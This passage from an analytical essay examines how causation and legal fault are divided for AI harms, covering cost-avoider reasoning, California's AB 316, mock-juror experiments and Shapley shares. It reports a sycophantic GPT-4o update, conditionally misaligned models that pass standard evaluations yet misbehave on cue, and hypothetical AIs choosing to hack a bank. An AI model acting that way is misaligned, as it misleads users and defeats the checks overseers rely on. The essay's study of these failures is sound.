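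xAI's choice of cause may also have depended on what it wanted to keep, as Kronfeldner's account would predict. In the revised instructions, xAI still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The company had blamed wording it was willing to remove, but it kept a more careful version of the attitude behind that wording.

However, xAI described the model's own reasoning as part of the cause when it explained two problems with Grok 4, a newer model. According to the explanation quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI's immediate fix was to change the prompts, but The Decoder reported that it also intended to change the model itself to correct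 the searches for Musk's views.

### The cheapest cost avoider

When several parties could each prevent a harm, each has a reason to wait for the others to act. A rule that assigns the cost of the harm in advance can remove that reason. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way he proposed was to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because it knows it will have to pay for accidents.

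Suppose the dose check costs the pharmacy $2,000 a year, mostly in staff time spent on correct answers that it blocks, and retraining would cost the developer $600,000. Suppose also that a phone call to a pharmacist costs a customer $3 in time. At the rates assumed earlier, about 50 customers a day send such a message and one of them sees a dangerous schedule, so all 50 would have to phone to prevent one overdose. Those calls would cost about $55,000 a year, which makes the pharmacy the cheapest cost avoider.

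If 1,000 similar businesses use the same model, their checks would cost $2 million a year in total, while retraining by the developer would still cost $600,000. But the earlier example assumed that retraining removes only nine-tenths of the dangerous schedules, so about 36,500 a year would remain across the 1,000 businesses. The checks would prevent those as well, for an extra $1.4 million in the first year, or about $38 per schedule. If a dangerous schedule does more than $38 of harm on average, which seems likely, the checks are still the better choice. This calculation leaves out any bad advice unrelated to maximum doses that retraining might also prevent.

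Courts will seldom have figures this exact. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier test, based on which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The customer is poorly placed because they can't learn how often the model gives dangerous answers. The developer can measure the model's deference across many kinds of message, and the pharmacy knows whether its own check is on. For doubtful cases, Calabresi had also suggested placing the cost on whoever could most easily pay the right party to act. This is another reason to charge one of the companies, because they already have a contract and can negotiate who will do what.

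This is close to what Hart and Honoré's critics wanted courts to ask. The drawback is that a party can end up paying because its precautions are cheap, not because it behaved worse than anyone else. If the customer had invented the doctor's approval, the dose check might still have been the cheapest way to prevent the harm, but many people would think it unfair to make the pharmacy pay. Calabresi could reply that fairness limits the rule, and his book treats justice as a constraint on reducing costs. But then the rule no longer settles the choice by itself.

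### California's AB 316

California has adopted a much narrower rule, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy but lets them name other causes. AB 316 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It added the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, described it in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) as a way to ensure accountability and referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

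The statute defines AI broadly enough to include the pharmacy's chatbot. If the customer sued in California, neither the developer nor the pharmacy could argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. This would apply to the pharmacy even if it had only API access, because it used the model. The court would therefore not have to decide whether a model's choice could be a deliberate act, in Hart and Honoré's sense, that replaces people's earlier actions as the cause.

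The prohibition, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", does not make either company liable. The customer would still have to establish a claim, such as that a company had failed to take ordinary care, which California Legislature (2025) lists as an existing duty in its analysis of the bill. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to a summary by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, they may also present evidence about the comparative fault of others, so the developer could point to the missing check and the pharmacy to the training. Defendants also appear to be able to argue that the user misused the product, as OpenAI did in *Raine v. OpenAI*, since that argument concerns a person's conduct.

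Autonomy and unforeseeability may be the hardest arguments to tell apart. A company is not allowed to argue that the model acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. The second argument is weak in the pharmacy case because either company could have found the failure by testing. It would be stronger if an agent harmed someone through a long series of steps that had never occurred in any test. The company's evidence that it could not have foreseen those steps might be much the same evidence it would have used to show that the agent acted autonomously.

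## Experiments on how people choose between user, developer and AI

California's law bars a company from arguing in court that its AI acted autonomously, but jurors may still think it did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested when people see an AI as the cause of a harm and when they see a person or company behind the AI as the cause. They ran five online studies with British and American participants. In every story, either an AI or a man called Henry Brown hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

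Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, which is the but-for test turned into a matter of degree. They rated the parties separately, so the numbers don't have to add up to 100. The average ratings for causality were:

| Study | What happens | Brown | AI | Developer |
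|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| 2 | Brown orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| 2 | Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| 2 | The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
| 3 | The AI orders the hack, and Brown carries it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
| 3 | The AI asks for money, and Brown chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
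| 4 | Brown orders the hack; the developer had ignored a test result | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | Brown asks for money; the developer had skipped tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | Brown orders the hack; the AI has two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 and 56.7 | – |
| 5 | Brown asks for money; the AI has two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 and 78.4 | – |

For Study 5, the first AI figure is for a language model that plans the hack and the second is for a tool that carries it out.

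### An innocent request and a criminal one

In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked a widely used AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided on its own to hack the bank. They rated the AI almost twice as causal as Brown (80.4 against 42.2) and blamed it more (78.4 against 45).

This story can't show why participants saw the AI as more of a cause than Brown, because the AI acted last, broke the law and chose the crime, while Brown did none of these things. When participants explained their answers in writing, 26% of the responses mentioned intentions or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm, but people may not know what influenced them. Participants also thought the losses would have been more likely without Brown (38) than without the AI (16). They apparently considered the AI more necessary, so part of the gap in causality may have nothing to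 do with selection.

The second study, with about 160 people, separates some of these explanations. When Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into the accounts, participants rated him more causal than the AI (82 against 62.2). The AI was still closer to the harm, and both had broken the law, so neither closeness nor rule-breaking explains the preference for Brown. This time participants thought the losses were about as likely without Brown (24) as without the AI (22). They saw the two as about equally necessary and still rated Brown well above the AI, which makes this a clear case of causal selection.

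Hart and Honoré's criterion of a deliberate act fits this result if people regard an AI that follows orders as not fully free. An earlier study by Vanessa Cheung, Mengxuan Helen Qiao and Lagnado used a similar story about two humans, and its participants generally favoured the person who carried out the act over the one who had ordered it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human, but not an AI, to be able to refuse an order. That is plausible, but they did not ask participants how free the AI seemed.

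Brown's two requests resemble those of the honest and lying customers in the pharmacy case. The ratings suggest that people would choose the lying customer as the cause much more readily than the honest one, as Hart and Honoré would. The AI's role is less similar, because the pharmacy's model made a mistake and did not set out to commit a crime.

In the third version, Brown only told the AI about his political ambitions. The AI worked out that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank. Participants rated this AI no more causal than the one Brown had asked for money, although it had much more autonomy. They may care whether the AI chose the crime rather than how it came to want the money. Brown's own causal rating still averaged 48, which is high for somebody who had asked for nothing. A rating near the middle of the scale may therefore mean only that the person appears in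 the story.

Participants seem to have distinguished at least partly between "cause" and "blame", though their ratings for the two usually moved in the same direction. When the AI followed Brown's criminal order, they gave it 62 for causality but only 47 for blame.

### The same acts with the roles reversed

In the third study, which had 160 participants, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. Participants rated Brown higher in both versions. Across the second and third studies, participants favoured the human as the cause whether the human ordered the crime and the AI carried it out or the reverse.

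Both the AI and Brown received higher ratings when they chose to hack than when they followed an order to do so. The AI's rating rose from 62.2 to 79.5 and Brown's from 84.4 to 92.7. Brown's may have risen less because it was already near the top of the scale. Ordinary people appear to treat a model's choice much like a deliberate act, which is some evidence that it could count as one, though they still hold a human more responsible for the same decision.

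The comparison has two weaknesses. Different people, recruited separately, judged the original and reversed stories. The reversed stories are also strange. The AI wants the money for its own political campaign, and one version calls it "rogue", so a person who robs a bank on its advice may seem unusually culpable.

### A developer that skipped or ignored safety tests

The fourth study added the AI's developer and analysed answers from 159 people. In the criminal version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest attacks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants rated Brown 85.7 and the developer 77.9, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. So they still saw the developer as a cause, even though Brown committed the crime deliberately. Hart and Honoré's exception for opportunities that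 people commonly exploit could explain this, since the developer had good reason to expect that someone would misuse the AI.

These participants also thought the losses would have been fairly likely without Brown (59) and much less likely without the developer's contribution (29). Perhaps they assumed another criminal would have used the AI the same way. If they had ranked the parties by how necessary each was, the developer would have ranked well above Brown.

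In the innocent version, Brown asked for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked. The developer had not done enough safety testing, and experts said that proper tests could have predicted the failure. Participants rated the developer 81.8 for causality, the AI 73.3 and Brown 38.1. The difference between the developer and the AI was again not significant, but participants clearly blamed the developer more (82.2 against 68.5). They rated the developer at least as high as the AI that broke into the accounts, even though the developer had only failed to do something long before the hack. This result fits the view that people readily treat an omission as a cause when somebody had a duty to act. It doesn't prove that the broken duty made the difference, because people may simply hold companies responsible for their products. A version in which the developer ran every test and found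 nothing would help to separate these explanations.

In the story, the developer also says that users are supposed to watch the AI continuously, which is another rule written by a party to the dispute. Brown broke this rule and still received a low rating, but every version of the story included the rule, so the study can't show how much it counted against him.

Participants considered the developer that skipped tests about as causal and as much to blame as the one that ignored a result, though they thought it was less able to foresee the losses (61.7 against 80.8). A company may therefore not seem less responsible if it never looks for a danger. However, Brown's conduct also differed between the two stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the developer knew.

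Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence makes people see the user as less of a cause but does not change their rating of the AI. In the innocent version, Brown's rating fell from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1, and the AI's fell from 79.5 to 73.3. Only Brown's fall was statistically significant, but the two falls did not differ significantly from each other, so there is little evidence that the developer affected one rating more than the other.

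### One AI or two components

In the fifth study, 160 people read about an AI with two components: a language model that interpreted Brown's request and planned the hack, and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, participants rated the tool as more causal than the language model (78.4 against 68.7), although the tool was following the language model's instruction to hack the accounts. Participants apparently gave some weight to closeness to the outcome when comparing two non-human causes. But the story also described the tool as taking customers' credentials "autonomously", which may have made it seem to act on its own. When Brown ordered the hack, the difference between the components was too small to be reliable.

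The effect on Brown was larger. His rating for the innocent request was 25, half his rating in the second study for the same behaviour. The ratings had no fixed total, so participants could rate two components without lowering Brown's rating. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people nevertheless spread responsibility across however many parties a story contains.

If that is right, the level of detail in an incident report could affect what readers see as the cause, even when the events are identical. A report that lists the pharmacy's language model, its software for looking up medicines and its output filter might make the customer seem less of a cause than one that mentions only "the chatbot".

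None of the five studies tests all four conditions in the pharmacy case. Training and deployment appear only through the developer's conduct before release, and no second company puts the AI into a service. Sampling doesn't appear at all, because participants never learned whether the AI would have made the same choice on another run. A future experiment could tell some participants that the AI hacks the bank in 2% of runs and others that it does so in 90%. If the preference for rare causes holds here, participants would give the 2% AI a higher rating, but they might instead see the 90% AI as more firmly committed to the crime.

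### Where fault goes when the AI can't bear it

In these experiments, people could blame an AI as much as they liked without making anyone pay. But a jury has to divide fault among people and companies, because the law does not treat an AI as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to the AI's share when 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. They recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample was more educated than a typical jury.

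Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with a kidney condition damaged his kidneys after a friend gave him an AI's diet plan and also advised him to fast. In the third, an AI leaked an unpublished novel, and in the fourth, an AI deleted a shop's business records while fixing a restaurant's website. Only the scammer, whom the police never found, intended the harm that the victim sued over. The company being sued had both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment can't show how jurors would choose between a developer and a separate deployer.

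Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault, under which conduct had to be careless and pass the but-for test, and harm of that kind had to be foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did this most often in the cases of the leaked novel and the deleted records, where the company's AI had contributed to the harm. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the AI for deleting the records without asking, and thought the company deserved no separate blame because it wasn't directly involved.

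Participants who thought of AI systems as having plans or feelings were hardly more likely to assign an AI a larger share of the fault. People may therefore not need to see an AI as similar to a person to blame it. But the questions about plans and feelings were about the AI systems participants used every day, and participants might have thought differently about the systems in the cases.

Next, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the 100% among the other three. To measure where the AI's share went, they needed to say where it should have gone, and they used two baselines. Their example is three participants who had all divided the fault for the leaked novel in the same way:

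| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

On the first baseline, the company takes the AI's whole share, so its own should rise from 40% to 55%. The first participant made exactly this change. By the same standard, the second participant misplaced eight points, giving two to the victim and six to the user.

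The second baseline keeps the remaining parties' shares in the same proportion to each other. Without the AI, their shares add up to 85%, so each one is divided by 0.85. The company's share becomes 40 / 0.85, or about 47%, the victim's about 12% and the user's about 41%. The second participant's answers matched these figures, so on this baseline that participant moved no fault. The third participant moved fault to the victim and the user on either baseline, and reduced the company's share.

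Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 answers. On the first baseline, fault moved to the victim or user in 71 of them (73%). On the second, it did so in 26 of 95 (27%). The second count leaves out two answers in which the AI had all the fault, because there were no proportions to preserve. So in most of the 71 answers, the victim and user gained about as much fault as they would have from rescaling, or less.

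The choice of baseline depends on the relationship between the company and its AI. If the AI is like an employee or a product, there is a good case for making the company absorb the AI's share. One participant said that the creator should bear the burden if a machine can't be held accountable. If the AI is more like a separate wrongdoer who can't pay, rescaling seems natural. Nguyen and colleagues use the first view to define "blame leakage" but don't fully commit to it. The 73% figure therefore shows that a victim or user can end up with more fault without any new finding about what they did, but not that jurors made a mistake that often.

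### Do people blame machines more or less than humans?

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) found that people sometimes blame a machine less than a human. Participants judged stories in which a car kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control, one driving and the other ready to intervene. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. If the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, they blamed the machine less than the human.

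The effect depended on whether the other driver was a human or a machine. When the main driver was a machine, its average rating was 68 if another machine failed to intervene and 57 if a human did, although the main driver had done the same thing in both cases. This pattern did not appear in a further study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found the opposite. Each car had only one driver, either human or machine, and separate groups of people judged the two kinds of driver making the same mistakes. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people rated the machines as more causal and more to blame. The differences were small, and the second study was inconclusive for simple driving situations. High expectations of the machines do not seem to explain the result, because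 participants had thought the machines more likely to make a mistake. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard anyway.

The number of drivers could explain much of the disagreement. When a human is also at fault in the story, people can shift responsibility from the machine to the human, but they can't do this when the machine drives alone. The studies also differed in what counted as the machine. Awad and colleagues combined the ratings for the car and the company that made it, whereas Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver. Participants in the Franklin study who wanted to hold the manufacturer responsible could express this only by rating the machine.

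In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared a human, a corporation and an AI that each made the same decision. The researchers expected people to blame the human most and the AI least. In later papers, Carro and Lagnado summarise the results as showing less blame for the AI than for the other two, while Nguyen and colleagues describe the blame as relatively similar for all three. It would be unwise to cite any of these experiments as evidence of how people judge "AI" in general.

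### Common judgments and correct ones

Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explanatory rather than normative, meaning that they study which causes people choose, not which they should choose. The difference is often obvious. Even if most people thought the customer's message caused the overdose, the missing dose check would still be the cheapest thing for the pharmacy to fix.

Common judgments matter more when the question is what ordinary people mean by a word. If a contract makes the pharmacy pay for harm that its chatbot "caused", and a court gives the word its everyday meaning, evidence of how people use it is relevant. A company deciding whether to settle a lawsuit also has good reason to care what a jury is likely to think, even if it believes the jury would be wrong.

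Experiments can also give a reason to distrust a judgment by showing that it depends on something people would not defend. Awad and colleagues worry that juries may be too lenient towards faulty machines in cars with shared control, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. Their ratings alone don't establish this, because the argument also depends on the premise that the same mistake by the same machine deserves the same rating whether its partner is a human or another machine. That premise is hard to reject, because both partners had the same job and failed at it in the same way.

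The contrast between Brown's two requests is easier to defend. He meant to rob the bank in only one of the stories, which is a good reason to blame him more in that one. It is a weaker reason for the bank to treat his request as the cause when it plans repairs, since the AI exploited the same security flaws in both. Brown's rating fell when the AI was described as having two components, even though his request was the same. An investigator whose finding depended on that description would need to justify it by something other than a change in the request.

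## Dividing a failure into causal shares

The mock jurors who divided 100% of the fault did so because the researchers asked them to. Someone might divide the causes of the pharmacy's failure in the same way, as "40% training, 60% prompt", but it isn't obvious what those numbers would measure. If a condition's share is the part of the harm that its absence would have prevented, then each of the four conditions has a share of 100%, because the absence of any one of them would have prevented all of the harm. The shares would then total 400%.

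In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that causal shares usually make no sense. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment. He concluded that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can assign a quantity of the event to each cause.

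### When contributions add

The two bricklayers have shares because the number of bricks each man lays doesn't depend on the other. If one lays 600 and the other 400, the wall loses 600 bricks without the first man, whether or not the second came to work. The mortar-mixer and the bricklayer can't be given shares in the same way, because there is no wall without both of them.

Some AI failures can be divided into shares, like the work of the two bricklayers. Suppose the pharmacy's service gives 50 harmful answers in a month. In 30 of them the model deferred to a customer, and in the other 20 the software that looks up medicines gave the model a wrong figure. Correcting one fault would not change the harmful answers caused by the other, so the model accounts for 60% of the harm and the software for 40%.

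These percentages describe the month as a whole. None of the 50 answers was 60% due to the model. Lewontin similarly distinguished between finding out which of two alternative causes produced a result and dividing a result between causes that produced it together. In *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* (Sober and Papineau), the philosopher Elliott Sober makes a related point about asking whether smoking or cholesterol caused a particular heart attack. The question may make sense if the two cause heart attacks in quite different ways. If they work in basically the same way, it may be as confused as asking whether a match lit because of the oxygen or because it was dry.

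### The Shapley value

There is a mathematical method that always produces shares adding up to 100%, even when conditions interact. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating. To apply it to a failure, start with none of the conditions and add them one at a time. Record how much the harm rises when each condition arrives, then average over every possible order:

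share of C = average over all orders of [harm with C and everything before it − harm with everything before it].

Four conditions can be added in 24 possible orders. In the pharmacy case, the harm occurs only when all four are present, so whichever comes last is assigned the whole harm. Each condition comes last in six of the 24 orders, so each has a share of one quarter.

Giving each condition a quarter is fair in one sense, because the case gives no reason to treat the four differently. But the shares depend on how many conditions the investigator lists. Suppose the pharmacy switched the dose check off and then ignored a reminder that would have led it to switch the check back on. Both were necessary, so an investigator could list them separately. With five conditions at one fifth each, the pharmacy's total rises from one quarter to two fifths and the developer's falls from one quarter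 to one fifth, although the events are the same. Each company therefore has an incentive to describe the other's part in more detail than its own. Adding the customer's working phone to the list would lower both companies' shares.

An investigator could prevent this by giving each party a single share, however many things it did, but the shares would then depend on how the work was divided among companies. If the developer and the pharmacy are separate companies, they hold two of the four shares, or half the total. If one company had both trained the model and run the service, there would be only three shares (the company, the customer and the draw), and the same conduct would count for a third.

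Other measures score each condition without dividing the failure into shares. The method that Yaacov and colleagues tested on simulated car crashes uses a condition's degree of responsibility. This equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing the condition would make a difference. In their example, obstacle 3 has a degree of one half, because removing it prevents the crash only if obstacle 1 is also removed. All four conditions in the pharmacy case have a degree of 1. Like the necessity-sufficiency scores, these degrees can add up to more than 1, which is harmless because readers are unlikely to mistake them for shares of a total.

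### Two conditions that raise the risk

Conditions often make a harm more likely without being strictly necessary. Suppose the dose check is off, and consider only whether training has left the model deferential and whether the message mentions a doctor. In 10,000 messages of each kind, the service gives these numbers of dangerous answers:

| | No mention of a doctor | Mention of a doctor |
|---|---|---|
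| Ordinary model | 1 (0.01%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Deferential model | 10 (0.1%) | 200 (2%) |

Together the two conditions raise the rate by 1.99 percentage points, from 0.01% to 2%. The training's share of that rise depends on how we count:

| Method | Training | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Training counted first | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Training counted last | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Shapley value | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Logarithmic scale | 43.5% | 56.5% |

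If we count training first, it raises the rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, which is 0.09 points, or 4.5% of the total increase. If we count it last, it raises the rate from 0.2% to 2%, which is 1.8 points, or 90.5%. The Shapley value averages these two shares.

A condition isn't less important just because it came earlier, so the order of events isn't enough reason to count the training first, even though the developer finished training the model before the customer wrote anything. Advertisers have a similar problem. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the "last-click" rule, which gives all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked on. Earlier display advertisements get no credit under this rule, despite evidence that they make people respond more strongly to later ones.

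On a logarithmic scale, each condition's share is the same whichever condition comes first. The deferential training multiplies the rate by 10 whether or not the customer mentions a doctor, and mentioning a doctor multiplies it by 20 for either model. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the training's share is log 10 / log 200, or 43.5%. The two conditions don't interact on this scale, so their contributions add, as Lewontin requires.

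So whether two conditions interact can depend on the scale of measurement. A good reason not to use ratios here is that they hide the size of an increase. Sober compares a factor that raises the probability of an effect from 0.25 to 0.75 with one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003. Both triple the probability, but he says the first should count as more powerful. The pharmacy should presumably agree, because it cares how many customers see a dangerous answer. Increases from 1 to 10 and from 20 to 200 are both tenfold, but the first puts nine more people at risk and the second 180.

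The ranking of the two conditions is more reliable than their shares. Sober compares causes by removing each one while keeping the other. Removing the mention of a doctor lowers the rate by 1.9 points, and removing the deferential training lowers it by 1.8, so the prompt made slightly more difference. The prompt also ranks first if we add each condition on its own, use the Shapley value or take logarithms. With three or more interacting conditions, though, these methods can disagree about the ranking as well as the shares. Sober adds that the best-supported answer may be that both causes together produced the effect. In the pharmacy's case, the two together account for 1.99 points, more than either condition alone.

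Shares are also a poor guide to repairs. Retraining the model would prevent 180 of the 200 dangerous answers, or 90%, even though training's share is only 47.5%. If the pharmacy stopped customers from mentioning doctors, that would prevent 190 dangerous answers on its own, but only 19 if the developer had already retrained the model. The value of each repair depends on whether the other has already been made, which a fixed percentage can't express.

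### Choosing a rule for dividing

Luo and colleagues are more optimistic about shares. Their main example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data they use, lung cancer rates were 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Removing only smoking would eliminate about 85% of the worker's risk, and removing only asbestos would eliminate about 79%, so the two shares add up to far more than 100%.

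Their solution begins with the different ways in which the worker might have developed the disease. Perhaps the cancer needed both exposures, or smoking alone was enough, or asbestos alone was enough, or either would have been enough, or the worker would have developed it anyway. An investigator first decides how to divide responsibility in each of these situations, and then averages the results according to how probable each situation is. Luo and colleagues tried four sets of decisions on the same data:

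| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single active cause takes everything and two split it equally | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| The worker's existing vulnerability takes a larger part | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Smoking takes a larger part | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| The workplace exposure takes a larger part | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

Some of these rules make smoking the main cause of the cancer, and the last one makes it asbestos. Medical evidence can't show which rule to use. Luo and colleagues suggest that the workplace rule suits cases where people judge negligent exposure to asbestos more blameworthy than smoking. They leave the general question of how to choose a rule to others.

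Even the equal split is a decision the investigator makes beforehand. An estimated 67% to 79% of such cancers needed both exposures, and in those cases the first rule assigns half to each. The final figure of 52% therefore mostly reflects that decision, though it looks like a measurement.

With the pharmacy's rates, the first rule gives the training

(2 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.01) / (2 × 2) = 47.25%.

The prompt gets 52.25%, and the remaining 0.5% goes to the background, since a few dangerous answers would have appeared anyway. These shares nearly match the Shapley values because both methods assign 0.945 points to training. The Shapley calculation divides that by the rise of 1.99 points, and Luo and colleagues divide it by the full rate of 2.

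Their method also assumes that neither exposure ever prevents cancer in anyone. For a chatbot, this would mean that mentioning a doctor never prevents a dangerous answer. That is doubtful, because a random number that leads to a safe answer when the customer mentions a doctor might lead to a dangerous one when the customer doesn't.

### Changes that looked harmless separately

Testing conditions one at a time can miss most of their combined effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began reversing the update three days after releasing it.

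OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes acting together. The changes were meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change "had looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

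OpenAI says its engineers often test many small adjustments independently and then combine them into one model. An independent test measures a change's effect when it is counted first. In the pharmacy example, such a test would measure the 0.09 points that deferential training adds by itself, but not the 1.8 points it adds when customers mention doctors. To measure the larger effect, engineers would have to leave one change out of the finished update and train the model again. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways.

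However, OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the changes interacted. Each one could have made the model slightly more sycophantic, with the effects adding up until users noticed. OpenAI had no test before launch that specifically tracked sycophancy, so small increases could have gone unseen. The lack of such a test also explains why its evaluations of the combined model looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Restoring the earlier version removed all the changes at once, which is good evidence that the update was responsible but doesn't show how to divide the effect among the changes.

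*Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides clearer evidence of an interaction between training and prompt. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The study tested three ways of preventing this: mixing harmless examples into the training data, further training afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which training prompts explicitly request the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Some of the resulting models showed no misalignment on standard evaluations but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues associated with the bad examples.

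Even if measured correctly, the bad training would appear to have contributed nothing when these models were tested with ordinary prompts, and a great deal when every prompt included the cues. The experiments were small and artificial, and the three remedies often helped, since they also made the models misbehave less often when the cues were present. But a developer that reports a misbehavior rate of 0% needs to say which prompts it used.

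### Shares of variation

Several recent studies do report percentages for the model, the prompt and sampling. These are shares of variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), researchers measured how much of the variation in models' answers came from each source:

| | Originality | Fluency |
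|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Variation within a model, from sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The prompt mattered much more for originality than for fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas. So nobody can say in general how much of a model's output is due to the prompt. According to the study, anyone who draws only one answer per prompt may also mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt or the model.

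*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that models from different providers gave to the same calls. On average, differences between the calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance. Another 33.4% came from some providers' models scoring consistently higher or lower than others. The remaining 32.2% came from models disagreeing about particular calls and from any random variation, which the analysis doesn't separate. For integrity scores, differences between the calls explained only 13% of the variance.

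From these figures, a researcher who wants to score calls learns that the choice of provider can matter as much as the calls themselves. But a developer can't use them to explain any single answer or to decide what to change. The figure of 40.94% for the choice of model combines everything that differs between models. *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (Taylor, 2006) criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring this distinction between effects and the measurable factors behind them. Knowing that varieties of a crop differ in yield is only a first step towards finding out which genes are responsible.

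Lewontin's main objection was that shares of variance depend on how common each condition happens to be. The pharmacy's four rates can show why. Suppose researchers collect results from many models and messages. The part of the variance that comes from training is

p(1 − p) × a²,

where p is the proportion of models that are deferential and a is the average number of points that deferential training adds. If nearly all models are deferential, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the training explains hardly any variation however dangerous it is. If more customers mention doctors, a rises, because that is when the training does most of its damage. The training's share therefore depends on what customers write:

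| Deferential models | Messages that mention a doctor | Training | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 84% | 7% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 12% | 8% |

The four rates and the effect of retraining any particular model are the same in every row, yet training's share ranges from 9% to 80%. If every model were deferential, training's share would be zero, though retraining would still prevent nine in ten of the dangerous answers to messages that mention a doctor.

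Lewontin showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance instead of reducing it by that source's share. In the first row of the table, the prompt accounts for 40% of the variance. If every customer mentioned a doctor, the prompt would no longer vary, but the total variance would rise by about a fifth, because the two kinds of model differ most on those messages.

The mathematics behind these studies also limits what they can find. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the assumptions it uses to divide variance, including that effects add up except for interactions between pairs of factors. Such an analysis has no separate term for a harm that needs four conditions at once. If researchers use only one model at one temperature, the calculation also leaves out the direct effects of both. The study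 recommends that researchers report how much their results change with the model and the temperature, alongside the results.

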